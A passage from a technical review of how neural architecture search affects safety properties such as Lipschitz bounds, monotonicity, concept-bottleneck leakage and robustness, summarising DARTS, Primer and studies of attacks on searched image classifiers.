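Enforcing a Lipschitz bound reduces accuracy far more in language models. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained models with 145 million weights to predict the next piece of text, using averaged skip connections and a modified form of attention. With a bound of 10, the model was right 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy required raising the bound to $10^{264}$, which is too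 large to certify anything useful. The model's true sensitivity is probably far lower, since its largest internal value on one batch of text was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. But a measurement on one batch is not a guarantee, and it may not hold for a network that a search produces.

### Monotonic networks

A network is monotonic in an input if raising that input never lowers the output. A hospital might want this from a network that estimates risk, so that a larger tumor never lowers the estimate. Training can encourage monotonicity with a penalty, but only near the training data. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) studies networks that are monotonic by construction. In the simplest version, no weight is negative and no activation function (the nonlinear step between layers) ever decreases. Each layer then preserves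 order, so any chain of layers does too.

Plain skip connections preserve monotonicity, because if $f(x)$ increases with $x$, so does $x + f(x)$. Flipping the sign of a layer's output leaves a Lipschitz bound unchanged but can destroy monotonicity. Designers therefore have to work out the allowed combinations separately for each property they want to protect.

A protected space can also be too small for the task. With non-negative weights and ReLU activations, a network can represent only convex functions, whose slope never decreases as the input rises. No search of that space can find a network that models a risk that climbs steeply and then levels off. Sartor and colleagues proved that four layers are enough to approximate any monotonic function if the activations alternate between ReLU and its mirror image, $-\text{ReLU}(-x)$.

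In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) used monotonic networks to prove that systems such as road traffic never enter an unsafe state. The network gives every state a number, low for starting states and high for unsafe ones, and the proof shows that the system can never move from low to high. When the system is monotonic too, and any state above an unsafe state is also unsafe, the largest number in a box of states is at its top corner, so checks at the corners cover the whole box. They certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables this way. The architecture guarantees only that checking corners is enough, and each trained network still has to pass the checks.

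### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts and then computes its answer from those predictions. For the hospital's scans, the concepts might include "irregular border" and "calcium deposit", and a radiologist could read them and correct mistakes. A search can easily preserve this layout because, if every path from image to diagnosis runs through the concept layer, it can redesign everything before and after that layer without opening another path.

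But the layout doesn't control what information the numbers in the concept layer carry. (Limits on opaque serial depth, which is how much a language model can compute between readable steps, leave a similar gap, because they don't ensure that the text reflects the computation.)

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues in which a model classifies handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, such as "this is a 3" and "this is a 4". If all ten digits are equally common, true yes-or-no answers for these concepts would allow at most 60% accuracy, because they identify only the 3s and 4s, a fifth of the images, and the model would have to guess on the rest. The model can beat that limit because its second stage receives probabilities instead. For example, if the first stage outputs a 0.01 probability that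 a 7 is a 3 and a 0.04 probability that an 8 is a 3, the second stage can learn to use the difference.

Researchers call this leakage. It also occurs with concepts that are unrelated to the task, and even with empty ones. According to the 2022 paper, this happens because the concept predictor projects each image onto a few directions, and the projection keeps some of the original data's structure whether or not the directions mean anything.

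*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as accuracy above the best that the true concepts allow, so a digit model with 70% accuracy would have 10 points of it. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses information theory instead:

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

Here $H$ is uncertainty, $y$ is the correct answer, $c$ is the yes-or-no concepts and $\hat{c}$ is the probabilities. The result measures how much the probabilities reveal about the answer to someone who already knows the yes-or-no values.

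Leakage makes the concept layer misleading to read, and it can cause corrections to make the diagnosis worse. If a radiologist corrects a probability of 0.04 to exactly 0, the change also removes the extra information that the second stage relied on.

Leakage raises accuracy, so a search that scores designs on accuracy may favor those that leak more. Concept embedding models, which people designed by hand, give each concept a vector instead of one number to ease the conflict between accuracy and interpretability. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), these richer vectors tend to leak more.

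The simplest fix is to round each probability to yes or no before the second stage receives it. This removes the small differences that the digit model used, along with the accuracy they provided. Rounding also can't ensure that a yes means the labeled concept is present, particularly if both stages are trained together for the final answer. Other fixes restrict which concepts can affect which decisions. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* does this with a fixed structure of permitted links and reports less leakage. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) arranges the concepts in a decision hierarchy, so each prediction depends on fewer of them. It matched the accuracy of ordinary concept bottlenecks with the same number of concepts while reducing leakage, which suggests that some leakage can be removed without losing accuracy.

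A model can also have a second route that bypasses its concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats such bypasses as a direct source of leakage. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) tested removing one from a language model. The model's bottleneck splits its internal state $h$ into a part $\hat{k}$ built from known concepts, a part $\hat{u}$ built from concepts without human labels, and a remainder $\varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$. The three parts always add up to $h$, so the bottleneck doesn't block any information. How much of the state a reader can interpret depends on how small training makes the remainder.

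Without the remainder, the concepts accounted for 100% of the state, but only because the model had no other place to store information. Its loss was higher throughout training, and it scored about 0.31 instead of 0.36 on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose sensible endings for short passages. The researchers kept the remainder, and a search that scored language ability would have kept it too.

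## Experiments on which parts a search keeps and which it drops

Most search spaces come with no proven guarantees, so researchers study what a search keeps by removing or swapping one part of a winning network, retraining it and comparing the accuracy. They did most of this work between 2018 and 2023, largely on image classifiers from the DARTS search space. The studies measured accuracy rather than safety, but they are still relevant because a search can wrongly keep or drop a safety module, such as a detector, just as it can a convolution.

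### Why DARTS fills its cells with skip connections

A skip connection passes its input on unchanged, so a cell made mostly of skip connections computes very little. In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019) ran DARTS on four simplified versions of its usual search space, S1 to S4. In S2, the only choices for each edge were a convolution and a skip connection, the two most common operations in the best-known DARTS cells. DARTS selected skip connections for almost every edge in S1, S2 and S3. In S4, the choices were a convolution and "noise", an operation that discards its input and outputs random numbers. DARTS selected noise for five of the cell's eight operations.

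The search's validation error kept falling while the networks it would have returned got worse, so the decline couldn't be detected from that error. Zela and colleagues also ran DARTS on a space of only 81 architectures, all of which they had already trained. It came close to the best one, then drifted away from it after about 40 passes through the data.

One likely cause is the last step, in which DARTS deletes all but the operations with the largest shares. If the loss changes steeply around the final values of $\alpha$, this deletion can raise it a lot. Zela and colleagues measured this steepness as the curvature of the validation loss with respect to $\alpha$. Across 24 architectures from S1, the correlation between curvature and test error was 0.867. Stopping the search when the curvature began to climb improved the results on every space and dataset they tried.

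In *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) tested whether an operation's share of the mixture measures its contribution. They took a trained mixture, fixed one edge to a single operation, trained the rest until it converged and measured the accuracy. In the search space S2, the skip connection had the largest share on 12 of 14 edges, but the convolution gave better accuracy on half of the edges.

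Their explanation starts from the observation that successive layers in a network with many skip connections all refine the same estimate. The ideal result, $m^*$, is the set of features that the rest of the network needs. If every edge is estimating $m^*$, the order of the edges should matter little. Swapping edges at random in a trained DARTS mixture lowered accuracy only from 88.4% to 81.1%, while swapping layers in VGG, an older network without skip connections, lowered it from 92.7% to 9.8%.

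Now take one edge with input $x$ and convolution output $o(x)$. The mixture is

$$p_{\text{skip}}\, x + p_{\text{conv}}\, o(x), \qquad p_{\text{skip}} + p_{\text{conv}} = 1$$

and both $x$ and $o(x)$ are estimates of $m^*$. The best mixture gives more weight to the more accurate one. If their errors are uncorrelated, the best share for the skip connection is

$$p_{\text{skip}} = \frac{\text{Var}(o(x) - m^*)}{\text{Var}(x - m^*) + \text{Var}(o(x) - m^*)}$$

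The input $x$ is usually closer to $m^*$ than $o(x)$ is, because $x$ already blends the operations on earlier edges, while $o(x)$ comes from a single convolution. If the error variances are 1 for $x$ and 3 for $o(x)$, the skip connection gets a share of 75%. As training improves the mixture, $x$ moves closer to $m^*$ and the share grows, as Wang and colleagues observed.

So a large share for the skip connection mostly means that the input was already good, and it was good because convolutions on earlier edges had improved it. Keeping the largest share on every edge deletes those convolutions too. Even on this one edge, the convolution was useful: the mixture has an error variance of 0.75, compared with 1 for the skip connection alone. (The argument doesn't explain S4. Noise is a worse estimate than a convolution, so by this formula it should get the smaller share.)

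Wang and colleagues replaced the final step. On each edge, their method removes each operation in turn, keeps the one whose removal lowers validation accuracy most, and trains the mixture a little longer before moving to the next edge. The table gives test error on CIFAR-10.

| Space | Choices on each edge | DARTS | DARTS, stopped early | DARTS, selecting by contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Two operations, chosen separately for each edge | 3.84% | 3.01% | 3.50% |
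| S2 | Convolution, skip | 4.85% | 3.26% | 2.79% |
| S3 | Convolution, skip, zero | 3.34% | 2.74% | 2.49% |
| S4 | Convolution, noise | 7.20% | 3.71% | 2.64% |

On the full DARTS space, the new final step cut the average error of the faster version of DARTS from 3.00% to 2.61%. Some of that reduction came from the extra training, which alone brought the error to 2.85%. The method also worked about as well when all operations kept equal shares throughout the search, so learning the shares added little.

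A search can therefore drop a useful part because it estimates the part's value badly. Even if the hospital made its detector a candidate operation and added missed errors to the loss, DARTS could still delete the detector because its share is small. This worry still applies to recent work. *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* (2024) describes a search that includes robustness in its objective but still picks the final network by DARTS's original rule. The hospital could apply Wang and colleagues' test to its detector by deleting it from the trained mixture and counting how many more errors get through.

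### Random search does almost as well

DARTS can fill a cell with skip connections, but its published networks still did well. This is largely because nearly every network in its usual search space does well.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, compared DARTS with a random search. The random search trained one set of weights for the whole search space, using a different random architecture for each batch of data. It then scored thousands of random architectures with those weights and returned the best. On CIFAR-10, the result had an error of 2.85%, compared with 2.76% for DARTS. On a standard language task, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 55.5, compared with 55.7 for DARTS. Repeat runs of the random search were weaker, with an average error of 2.92% over six runs and a perplexity of 56.5, so DARTS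 probably has a small advantage on images. The original DARTS results suggested a much larger advantage, but their random baseline, which had an error of 3.29%, was chosen from only 24 architectures.

The same experiments also showed that short trials can be unreliable. Li and Talwalkar ran DARTS four times and trained the resulting networks for 100 passes through the data and then for 600. The network that ranked first at 100 passes ranked last at 600.

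Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, extended the comparison to eight search methods and five image datasets. For each method, they trained eight networks that it had found and eight drawn at random from its search space, with the same training recipe. They then computed the relative improvement

$$RI = 100 \times \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{search}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{random}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{random}}}$$

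from the average accuracies. This is an easy test to pass, because a search only has to beat the average random network rather than the best one. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the search did worse than that average. The results ranged from −3.44 to 2.87, and those for DARTS from −0.13 to 0.32.

Yang and colleagues also trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space, and all scored between 96.18% and 97.56% on CIFAR-10. When they replaced the candidate operations with a deliberately poor set, including large $11 \times 11$ convolutions, the distribution of scores shifted down by only 0.18 points. The training recipe mattered far more, with accuracy differing by over 3 points between the plainest recipe and the most elaborate. So people determined most of the accuracy when they designed the cell's basic layout and the training recipe, before any search began.

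When architectures' scores fall within a narrow range, the search selects only weakly for or against a safety module. Retraining the same architecture with a different random seed changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average, more than the 0.1-point loss assumed for the detector, and about a quarter of all pairs of architectures switched order.

The choice of network can still affect safety when selection on accuracy is weak. Jung and colleagues found large differences in robustness among designs of the same size in another search space. A search that scores accuracy chooses partly by luck among DARTS networks that are nearly equal in accuracy. If their robustness varies as widely as in that other search space, the safety of the chosen network also depends on luck.

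### Wide, shallow cells that train fast

Cell-based searches tend to produce wide, shallow cells. In *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, Shu, Wang and Cai (2019) compared the wiring of five well-known searched cells and found that all five were close to the widest and shallowest that their search spaces allowed. They defined a cell's depth as the number of connections on the longest path from input to output, and its width as the combined width of the nodes that read directly from the cell's inputs, counting a node only in part if it also reads from other nodes. With four intermediate nodes of width $c$, the shallowest possible cell has depth 2 and the widest has width $4c$. The DARTS cell has depth 3 and width $3.5c$.

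Shu and colleagues traced the preference for wide, shallow cells to proxy evaluation, because short training runs overrate networks that learn quickly. To test this, they randomly rewired the DARTS cell to make deeper and narrower variants. The original trained fastest, and the deeper the variant, the more slowly it trained. At a high learning rate, one of the deep variants did not learn at all. Changing the operations while keeping the wiring made almost no difference to training speed.

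They also proved a simplified version of the result for cells without nonlinear steps. In the widest cell, node $i$ computes $W_i x$ directly from the input. In the narrowest, it computes $W_i W_{i-1} \cdots W_1 x$, so a change to $W_i$ acts on a signal that all the earlier matrices have already stretched. The bound on how abruptly the gradient for $W_i$ can change is larger by the factor

$$\lambda_1 \lambda_2 \cdots \lambda_{i-1}$$

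where $\lambda_j$ is the largest eigenvalue of $W_j$. If each is 1.5, the factor for the fourth node is $1.5^3 \approx 3.4$. Gradient descent has to take smaller steps when gradients change abruptly, so the narrow cell learns more slowly.

Networks that trained fast were not reliably more accurate. When Shu and colleagues rewired the five cells to be as wide and shallow as possible and trained them fully, error fell for all five on CIFAR-100 but rose for four of the five on CIFAR-10 and for all five on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The searches had selected for a property that their designers never chose as a goal and that may also affect how easily attackers can fool the network. A short trial would also undervalue any safety module that slows early training, even if the fully trained network performs just as well with it.

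### Operations that make no difference

By 2022, researchers had enough trained networks to study the whole DARTS space at once. Wan, Ru and colleagues (2022), in *On Redundancy and Diversity in Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, started from a collection of more than 50,000 architectures, which random sampling and over ten search methods had produced, and examined the most accurate 5%. For every operation in an architecture $a$, they computed

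$$\text{importance} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} y(a_m) - y(a)$$

where $y$ is accuracy and $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are the architectures that differ from $a$ only in that operation, either in its type or in where one of its ends connects. They counted an operation as important if this average change exceeded 0.1 percentage points in either direction, which is roughly the noise between training runs. Only a fraction of the operations passed.

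A model predicted these accuracies, so Wan and colleagues checked the result by actually training networks. They took 30 of the top architectures, each with 16 operations, and disabled the operations one at a time, starting with the least important and retraining from scratch each time. On average, they had to disable six before accuracy dropped significantly. Disabling almost half of the operations in this order lowered accuracy about as much as disabling the two most important ones. With only 30 networks, the test could have missed small drops, but it is hard to argue that all 16 choices were important for accuracy.

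A DARTS cell cannot bloat because it must contain eight operations, but the same requirement lets useless operations persist. Which operations end up in the cell is partly due to chance.

A few parts did matter. Of the top architectures, 98.5% contained a residual link, a skip connection that carries the cell's input around another operation, compared with about half of random architectures. Skip connections in other positions did not help. In 2019, skip connections had looked mainly like a sign that a search had failed. Wan and colleagues then generated architectures at random under two rules: include residual links from both inputs, and use only two types of convolution everywhere else. Two of the resulting architectures, trained at full size, had errors of 2.27% and 2.29% on CIFAR-10. The best of nine published searched architectures, trained the same way, also had an error of 2.27%.

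Searches in the DARTS space select the plain skip connection more consistently than any other part, and it breaks Lipschitz guarantees. A search that can add one will almost certainly do so, so engineers who want to keep the bound have to replace it with the weighted average in the search space.

### Searches that build networks from basic operations

The DARTS search space contains only parts that people had already found useful. Other researchers ran searches with much simpler building blocks to see which parts would appear.

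Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, evolved complete learning algorithms as short programs. In one experiment, they allowed only the operations that a small two-layer network needs and scored the programs on how well they copied such a network's outputs. When there was only one network to copy, the evolved program had that network's weights written into its code. Fixed weights no longer worked when there were 100 different networks to copy, and the evolved code instead learned the weights by backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each weight should change.

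They then started from empty programs with a list of 65 mathematical operations, none beyond high-school level. The task was to tell two kinds of small image apart. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved program beat a two-layer network designed by hand. The best program classified 84.06% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 82.22% for the hand-designed network. It averaged its weights over training and rescaled its gradients to a fixed size, both techniques that people already used.

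In further experiments, Real and colleagues linked particular parts to particular task conditions. They changed one condition at a time and ran evolution 30 times under each version, starting from the two-layer network.

| Part that evolved | Condition that favors it | Runs with the part | Runs with the part in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise added inside the network | 80 training examples instead of 800 | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
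| A learning rate that shrinks during training | 10 passes through the data instead of 100 | 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

These are the clearest results on how a score shapes a design, because the control runs show what happens without that selection pressure. They suggest that a search could produce an uncertainty detector if its score penalized wrong answers more than refusals. They also show that most runs can fail to produce a useful part, as happened with the added noise.

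*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) applied the approach to language models. Its search edited the program for one block of a Transformer, the standard design for language models, at the level of operations such as adding, taking a logarithm and multiplying matrices. It evaluated about 25,000 candidates by how well they predicted text after a fixed amount of computing. Because 78% of random programs as long as the Transformer's could not train for more than five minutes before their numbers became unstable, the researchers started the population from copies of the Transformer. They took this technique from the Evolved Transformer, a 2019 search by some of the same researchers. Attention was therefore present from the beginning, and the search had to preserve it rather than discover it.

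On the task used for the search, the winning design, Primer, matched the quality of an ordinary Transformer with less than half the computing. At 537 million weights, it needed 4.2 times less computing than the original T5, a Google language model.

### Helpful, neutral and costly parts in practice

So and colleagues also tested Primer's changes separately, which allows an unusually direct comparison with theory. In theory, a search should keep parts that improve its score, tend to remove parts that lower it, and keep or drop neutral parts by chance.

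| Change in Primer | Effect when tested | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring the output of ReLU | The largest improvement | Helpful |
| Small convolutions after each of attention's input projections | A large improvement | Helpful |
| Much wider inner layers | A large improvement at about 35 million weights, less in bigger models | Helpful at the scale of the search |
| Adjustable multipliers inside attention | An improvement, but usable only when all texts have the same length | Helpful in the conditions of the search |
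| An altered normalization formula | Not always effective | Mixed |
| Multiplying internal values by −1.12 | No meaningful difference | Neutral |
| Sharing weights between two of attention's projections | Usually worse | Costly |

As predicted, searches mostly kept the parts that helped, including Primer's two main changes and the residual links in the DARTS space. The exceptions, such as the convolutions that DARTS deleted, came from bad estimates of a part's value. Some parts help only under the conditions of the search, and two of Primer's changes lost much or all of their value outside them. A part that helps the score can also harm a safety property. The slope of a squared ReLU is $2x$ for positive inputs, which grows without limit, so adding it to a network with a Lipschitz certificate would invalidate the proof. A monotonic network would stay monotonic, because the function never decreases.

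Parts that make a network worse survived more often than a simple reading of the theory suggests. Primer beat about 25,000 candidates even though it contained a change that usually makes it worse. It may have inherited that change along with better ones, or the change may have looked useful in the short trials. DARTS did even worse, picking noise over convolutions in a search space designed to make convolutions the obvious choice. A detector's presence in the winning network is therefore weak evidence that the search kept it because it was useful.

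Neutral parts were common, as the theory predicts, and the software affected which parts were neutral. Primer's search ran on TensorFlow, a library that skips any instruction whose result does not feed into the output. A detector with its own separate output would never have run during the search, so it would have taken no time, and mutations could have scrambled its code without changing the score. AutoML-Zero checks each new program's predictions on a few examples and reuses an earlier program's score if the predictions match. A program with a working detector and one with a broken detector would get the same score, as long as both classified the images the same way.

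## Safety tests of networks that were searched for accuracy

The experiments on DARTS and Primer measured which parts a search keeps. Other studies took networks that a search had chosen for accuracy and measured properties it had not scored. Most test security, because standard attacks were already available.

Pang, Xi and colleagues ran the broadest comparison in *On the Security Risks of AutoML* (2021). They tested ten methods for designing cells (nine searches, including DARTS, plus random sampling) against seven hand-designed networks such as ResNet and DenseNet. They trained every network with the same recipe on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 60-class version of ImageNet with images shrunk to CIFAR size. The searched networks were usually a little more accurate, scoring 96.8% to 97.2% on CIFAR-10 against 95.1% to 96.8% for the hand-designed ones. They also tended to be more vulnerable to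 all five kinds of attack tested.

### Five attacks

The test of adversarial inputs used projected gradient descent (PGD), which alters an image in many small steps while keeping the change to each pixel within a set limit. The attack tried to make the network classify each image as either its second most likely class, which is easy, or its least likely class, which is hard. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded against the searched networks more than 90% of the time on the easy target and more than 75% on the hard one. It succeeded less often against the hand-designed networks, although the difference shrank as the limit rose and the attack began to succeed against all the networks.

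The searched networks also shared their weak spots. More than 300 of 1,000 images led to successful hard-target attacks on seven searched networks, compared with fewer than ten for seven hand-designed ones. A hospital that ran several searched networks to check one another would therefore gain less protection than it might expect.

Pang and colleagues tested the effect of poisoned data by giving random labels to up to 40% of the training images. When 20% of the CIFAR-100 training images had random labels, the searched networks lost about 4 percentage points more accuracy than the hand-designed ones.

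In a backdoor attack, an attacker alters a network so that it assigns a chosen class to any image carrying a particular pattern. On CIFAR-10, the attack worked almost every time on most of the searched networks and lowered their accuracy on ordinary images by less than 3 points, so an owner who checked only accuracy might not notice it.

A thief can copy a network by training another one on its answers. Pang and colleagues measured the mismatch between the two networks' answers as cross-entropy, where lower generally means a closer copy. After 8,000 queries, DenseNet copies scored 1.509 when the original was a ResNet, 1.245 when it was another DenseNet, and 1.115 when it was the DARTS network. ResNet copies scored nearly the same for all three originals, at 1.286, 1.288 and 1.272 respectively. Cross-entropy also falls when the original network is more confident, so it is an imperfect measure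 of how closely the copy matches.

The fifth attack, membership inference, is an attempt to determine whether a particular image was in the training data, which would matter to the hospital's patients. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. On CIFAR-100, the attack scored close to 0.5 against the hand-designed networks and averaged over 0.05 higher against the searched ones.

### Why fast training might make attacks easier

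Pang and colleagues trace these results to proxy evaluation, which favors networks that learn quickly. The loss of such networks tends to be smooth, meaning that its gradient changes slowly from one point to the next. Their gradients also tend to have low variance, meaning that different training images change the weights in similar ways.

A smooth loss can still be steep. A straight line is perfectly smooth whatever its slope, and a steep, straight loss is ideal for an attacker. PGD repeats the step

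$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(f(x_t), y))\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss for the correct class $y$, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ brings the image back within the limit. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, every step adds to the last. If it turns sharply, the steps partly cancel.

Training changes the weights while an attack changes the input, so the argument depends on a link between the two. Pang and colleagues prove one for networks with normalized weight matrices. If the gradient with respect to the weights changes at a rate of at most $L$, the gradient with respect to an input of $n$ numbers changes at a rate of at most $L/\sqrt{n}$. An architecture that speeds up training by lowering $L$ therefore also lowers the limit on how fast the input gradient can change.

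For poisoned data, they use a known bound on how far the loss remains above its best value after training:

$$\frac{D^2 + \sigma^2 \sum_t \alpha_t^2}{\sum_t (2\alpha_t - L\alpha_t^2)}$$

Here $D$ is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, $\sigma^2$ is the gradient variance and $\alpha_t$ is the size of training step $t$. If $D = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and training takes 100 steps of size 0.1, the bound is 0.2 with $L = 10$ and about 0.105 with $L = 1$. The smoother network fits its training data more closely, including any false labels. However, this form of the bound requires a convex loss, which neural networks don't have, so it supports the explanation only by analogy.

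The direct measurements are suggestive. The loss surfaces of two searched networks looked flatter than those of a ResNet and a DenseNet. Before training, gradient variance was over 100 times lower in the searched networks. But it rose during training, while the variance in the hand-designed networks barely changed, so the gap was narrower in the trained networks, which are what most attackers face.

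Pang and colleagues also changed the DARTS cell by hand and tested the resulting networks against attacks on CIFAR-10. They rewired one version to make it deeper, replaced the skip connections with convolutions in another, and did both in a third.

| Cell | Adversarial success, easy target | Adversarial success, hard target | Backdoor success | Membership inference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DARTS | 100.0% | 86.7% | 99.9% | 0.562 |
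| Deeper | 88.3% | 72.7% | 90.4% | 0.534 |
| No skip connections | 93.0% | 75.0% | 98.8% | 0.531 |
| Both changes | 82.0% | 65.6% | 84.2% | 0.527 |

This is the best evidence that the layout itself matters, because the training settings stayed the same. But both changes made the network more vulnerable to poisoned labels, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Pang and colleagues suggest that deeper cells also have more trouble fitting the clean data. Skip connections can't be the full explanation either, since ResNet and DenseNet have many of them.

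### Random designs from the same search space

In the backdoor and membership tests, most of the searched networks had similar scores, but the randomly sampled design scored differently. It came from the same kind of search space and had the same training, so Pang and colleagues attribute the difference to the particular layouts that searches select.

The wiring shows how strong that selection is. In four of the nine searched cells, every node reads directly from the cell's inputs, which is the shallowest arrangement possible. If each of the four nodes in a DARTS cell were assigned two earlier sources at random, this arrangement would have a 1 in 180 chance of occurring, because the nodes have 1, 3, 6 and 10 possible pairs of sources and $1 \times 3 \times 6 \times 10 = 180$.

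Pang and colleagues list one accuracy per dataset for random sampling, so their comparison may depend on a single randomly sampled network. On the shrunken ImageNet, random sampling also gave lower accuracy (72.2%) than the searched networks (73.0% or more).

A second study, *On Adversarial Robustness* by Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues, provides a better test. They drew random cells from the DARTS space in four runs and trained them by the standard DARTS procedure. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, the random networks classified 14.5% of images correctly on average, compared with 7.1% to 9.8% for three searched networks from the DARTS family. Their ordinary accuracy was about 1.5 points lower. The standard deviation across runs was 4.7 points, so a single random design would be a poor choice for safety. Still, the result supports the view that selection for accuracy lowers robustness in this space.

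### How the choice of attack changes the result

Devaguptapu and colleagues nevertheless view architecture search more favorably than Pang and colleagues do. They conclude that searched networks are more robust than hand-designed ones for small datasets and simple attacks. The simple attacks change the image in one large step, while their version of PGD takes ten smaller steps. The table shows how many CIFAR-10 images the networks still classified correctly under attack, with the same limit on how much each pixel could change.

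| Networks | No attack | One-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five hand-designed | 93.5–94.8% | 50.1–53.5% | 20.0–26.2% |
| Five searched | 96.9–97.9% | 51.7–66.1% | 3.2–11.1% |
| Random DARTS cells, average | 95.6% | not reported | 14.5% |
| Ensembles of small random networks, average | 93.8% | not reported | 21.7% |

The two studies mostly agree about PGD, and the favorable conclusion is based on a weaker, one-step attack. The PGD results matter more for security because an attacker can take more than one step.

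The evidence that searched networks are easier to attack is stronger than the evidence for Pang and colleagues' explanation, which is that their loss is smoother. If a searched network's gradient keeps its direction, one big step should work especially well against it. In the table, however, the DARTS network kept 58.5% accuracy after one step, compared with 52.4% for a ResNet. After ten steps, the DARTS network fell to 7.1% and the ResNet to 24.3%. Jung and colleagues, working from the theory that flatter losses are safer, found that a measure of the loss's curvature ranked designs in their own search space fairly well by robustness to weak attacks.

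Training also differed between the studies. Devaguptapu and colleagues used published weights or trained each network until it matched its published accuracy, so the training recipes varied. Their best DenseNet reached 94.8% on CIFAR-10, while Pang and colleagues' reached 96.7%. Across the ten networks in the first two rows of the table, the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under PGD is −0.94, but much of that reflects the gap between the two groups. Among the five hand-designed networks alone, it is 0.34.

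On CIFAR-100, a DenseNet and a DARTS network had nearly the same accuracy (82.44% and 82.43%), but under PGD attack the DenseNet's accuracy fell to 7.37% and the DARTS network's to 2.32%. At least in this pair, higher accuracy does not explain the DARTS network's weaker robustness.

On harder data the pattern is less clear, and searching for accuracy doesn't always produce a fragile network. Under PGD attack on ImageNet, the hand-designed networks had the right class among their top five answers for 1.6% to 10.5% of images, and the searched ones for 2.9% to 6.5%. The highest figure, 17.0%, came from an EfficientNet, which engineers had scaled up from a searched design. On a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, the DARTS network ranked second of nine.

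Stronger attacks can hide differences between designs. Valentim, Lourenço and Antunes (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches*, attacked published networks from two evolutionary searches, DENSER and NSGA-Net. Iterative attacks usually drove accuracy to zero or close to it, as they do with hand-designed networks. The exception was the DENSER network, which kept 18.1% accuracy when the attack limited the total change to the image rather than the change to each pixel. DENSER's search space has no skip connections, so this result fits the account by Pang and colleagues, but it comes from only one network. Valentim and colleagues also warn that some ways of rescaling pixels enlarge the attacker's changes before they reach the first layer, which can make a design look less robust than it is.

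*NERO-Net* reviewed this work in 2026. Its examples of robustness tests on networks not designed to resist attack were these two studies and the one by Jung and colleagues, all from 2023 or earlier.

An attacker could also target the search itself. Coalson, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off*, poisoned up to 10% of the images that DARTS used to choose a cell, then retrained the chosen cell on clean data. Carefully designed, barely visible changes to the images did not lower the cell's accuracy enough to make DARTS useless, and random wrong labels lowered it more. They also ran DARTS in reverse to look for the worst cell, and the resulting networks still averaged 93.5% accuracy, compared with 97.2% for normal DARTS. These experiments measured only accuracy, so they don't show whether an attacker could steer a search toward an accurate but fragile design.

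### Robustness across a complete search space

Jung and colleagues, who trained all their networks the same way, also ran ordinary searches in their space and compared the winning designs with the best ones available. The table shows results from one of these searches, which changes a design a little at a time and keeps the changes that improve accuracy. The figures are averages over 100 runs on CIFAR-10, and each attack could change any pixel by at most one brightness step.

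| Accuracy on | Best design in the space | Design chosen for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 94.68% | 94.65% |
| Images with noise, blur and other corruptions | 58.55% | 56.90% |
| One-step attack | 69.24% | 63.95% |
| Attack using only the network's outputs | 73.61% | 69.59% |
| PGD | 58.85% | 41.17% |
| PGD with automatic step sizes | 54.02% | 18.74% |

Choosing for accuracy gave nearly the best result on corrupted images but a poor one on the strongest attack. The figures in the middle column can come from different designs, so one design may not achieve them all, and the most robust designs may be less accurate on ordinary images. Without an average for all designs, the table also doesn't show whether the search reduced robustness or merely failed to increase it.

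Small changes to a network's architecture can greatly affect its robustness. Jung and colleagues found that replacing one particular convolution in the most accurate design with average pooling improved robustness to attack but lowered ordinary accuracy. A search that scores only accuracy would reject that change. They also found that rankings of designs on different kinds of corruption were mostly uncorrelated, so a hospital that tested a new design on blurred scans would learn little about how it ranks on noisy ones.

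### Calibration

A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the scans that it labels with 90% confidence, about 90% should be correct. This matters to a hospital that replaces its detector with a simple threshold on confidence. The usual measure sorts predictions into groups by confidence and averages the mismatch:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N} \, \big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

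where group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ predictions. If a network gives 95% confidence to every scan and gets 90% of them right, its error is 5 points.

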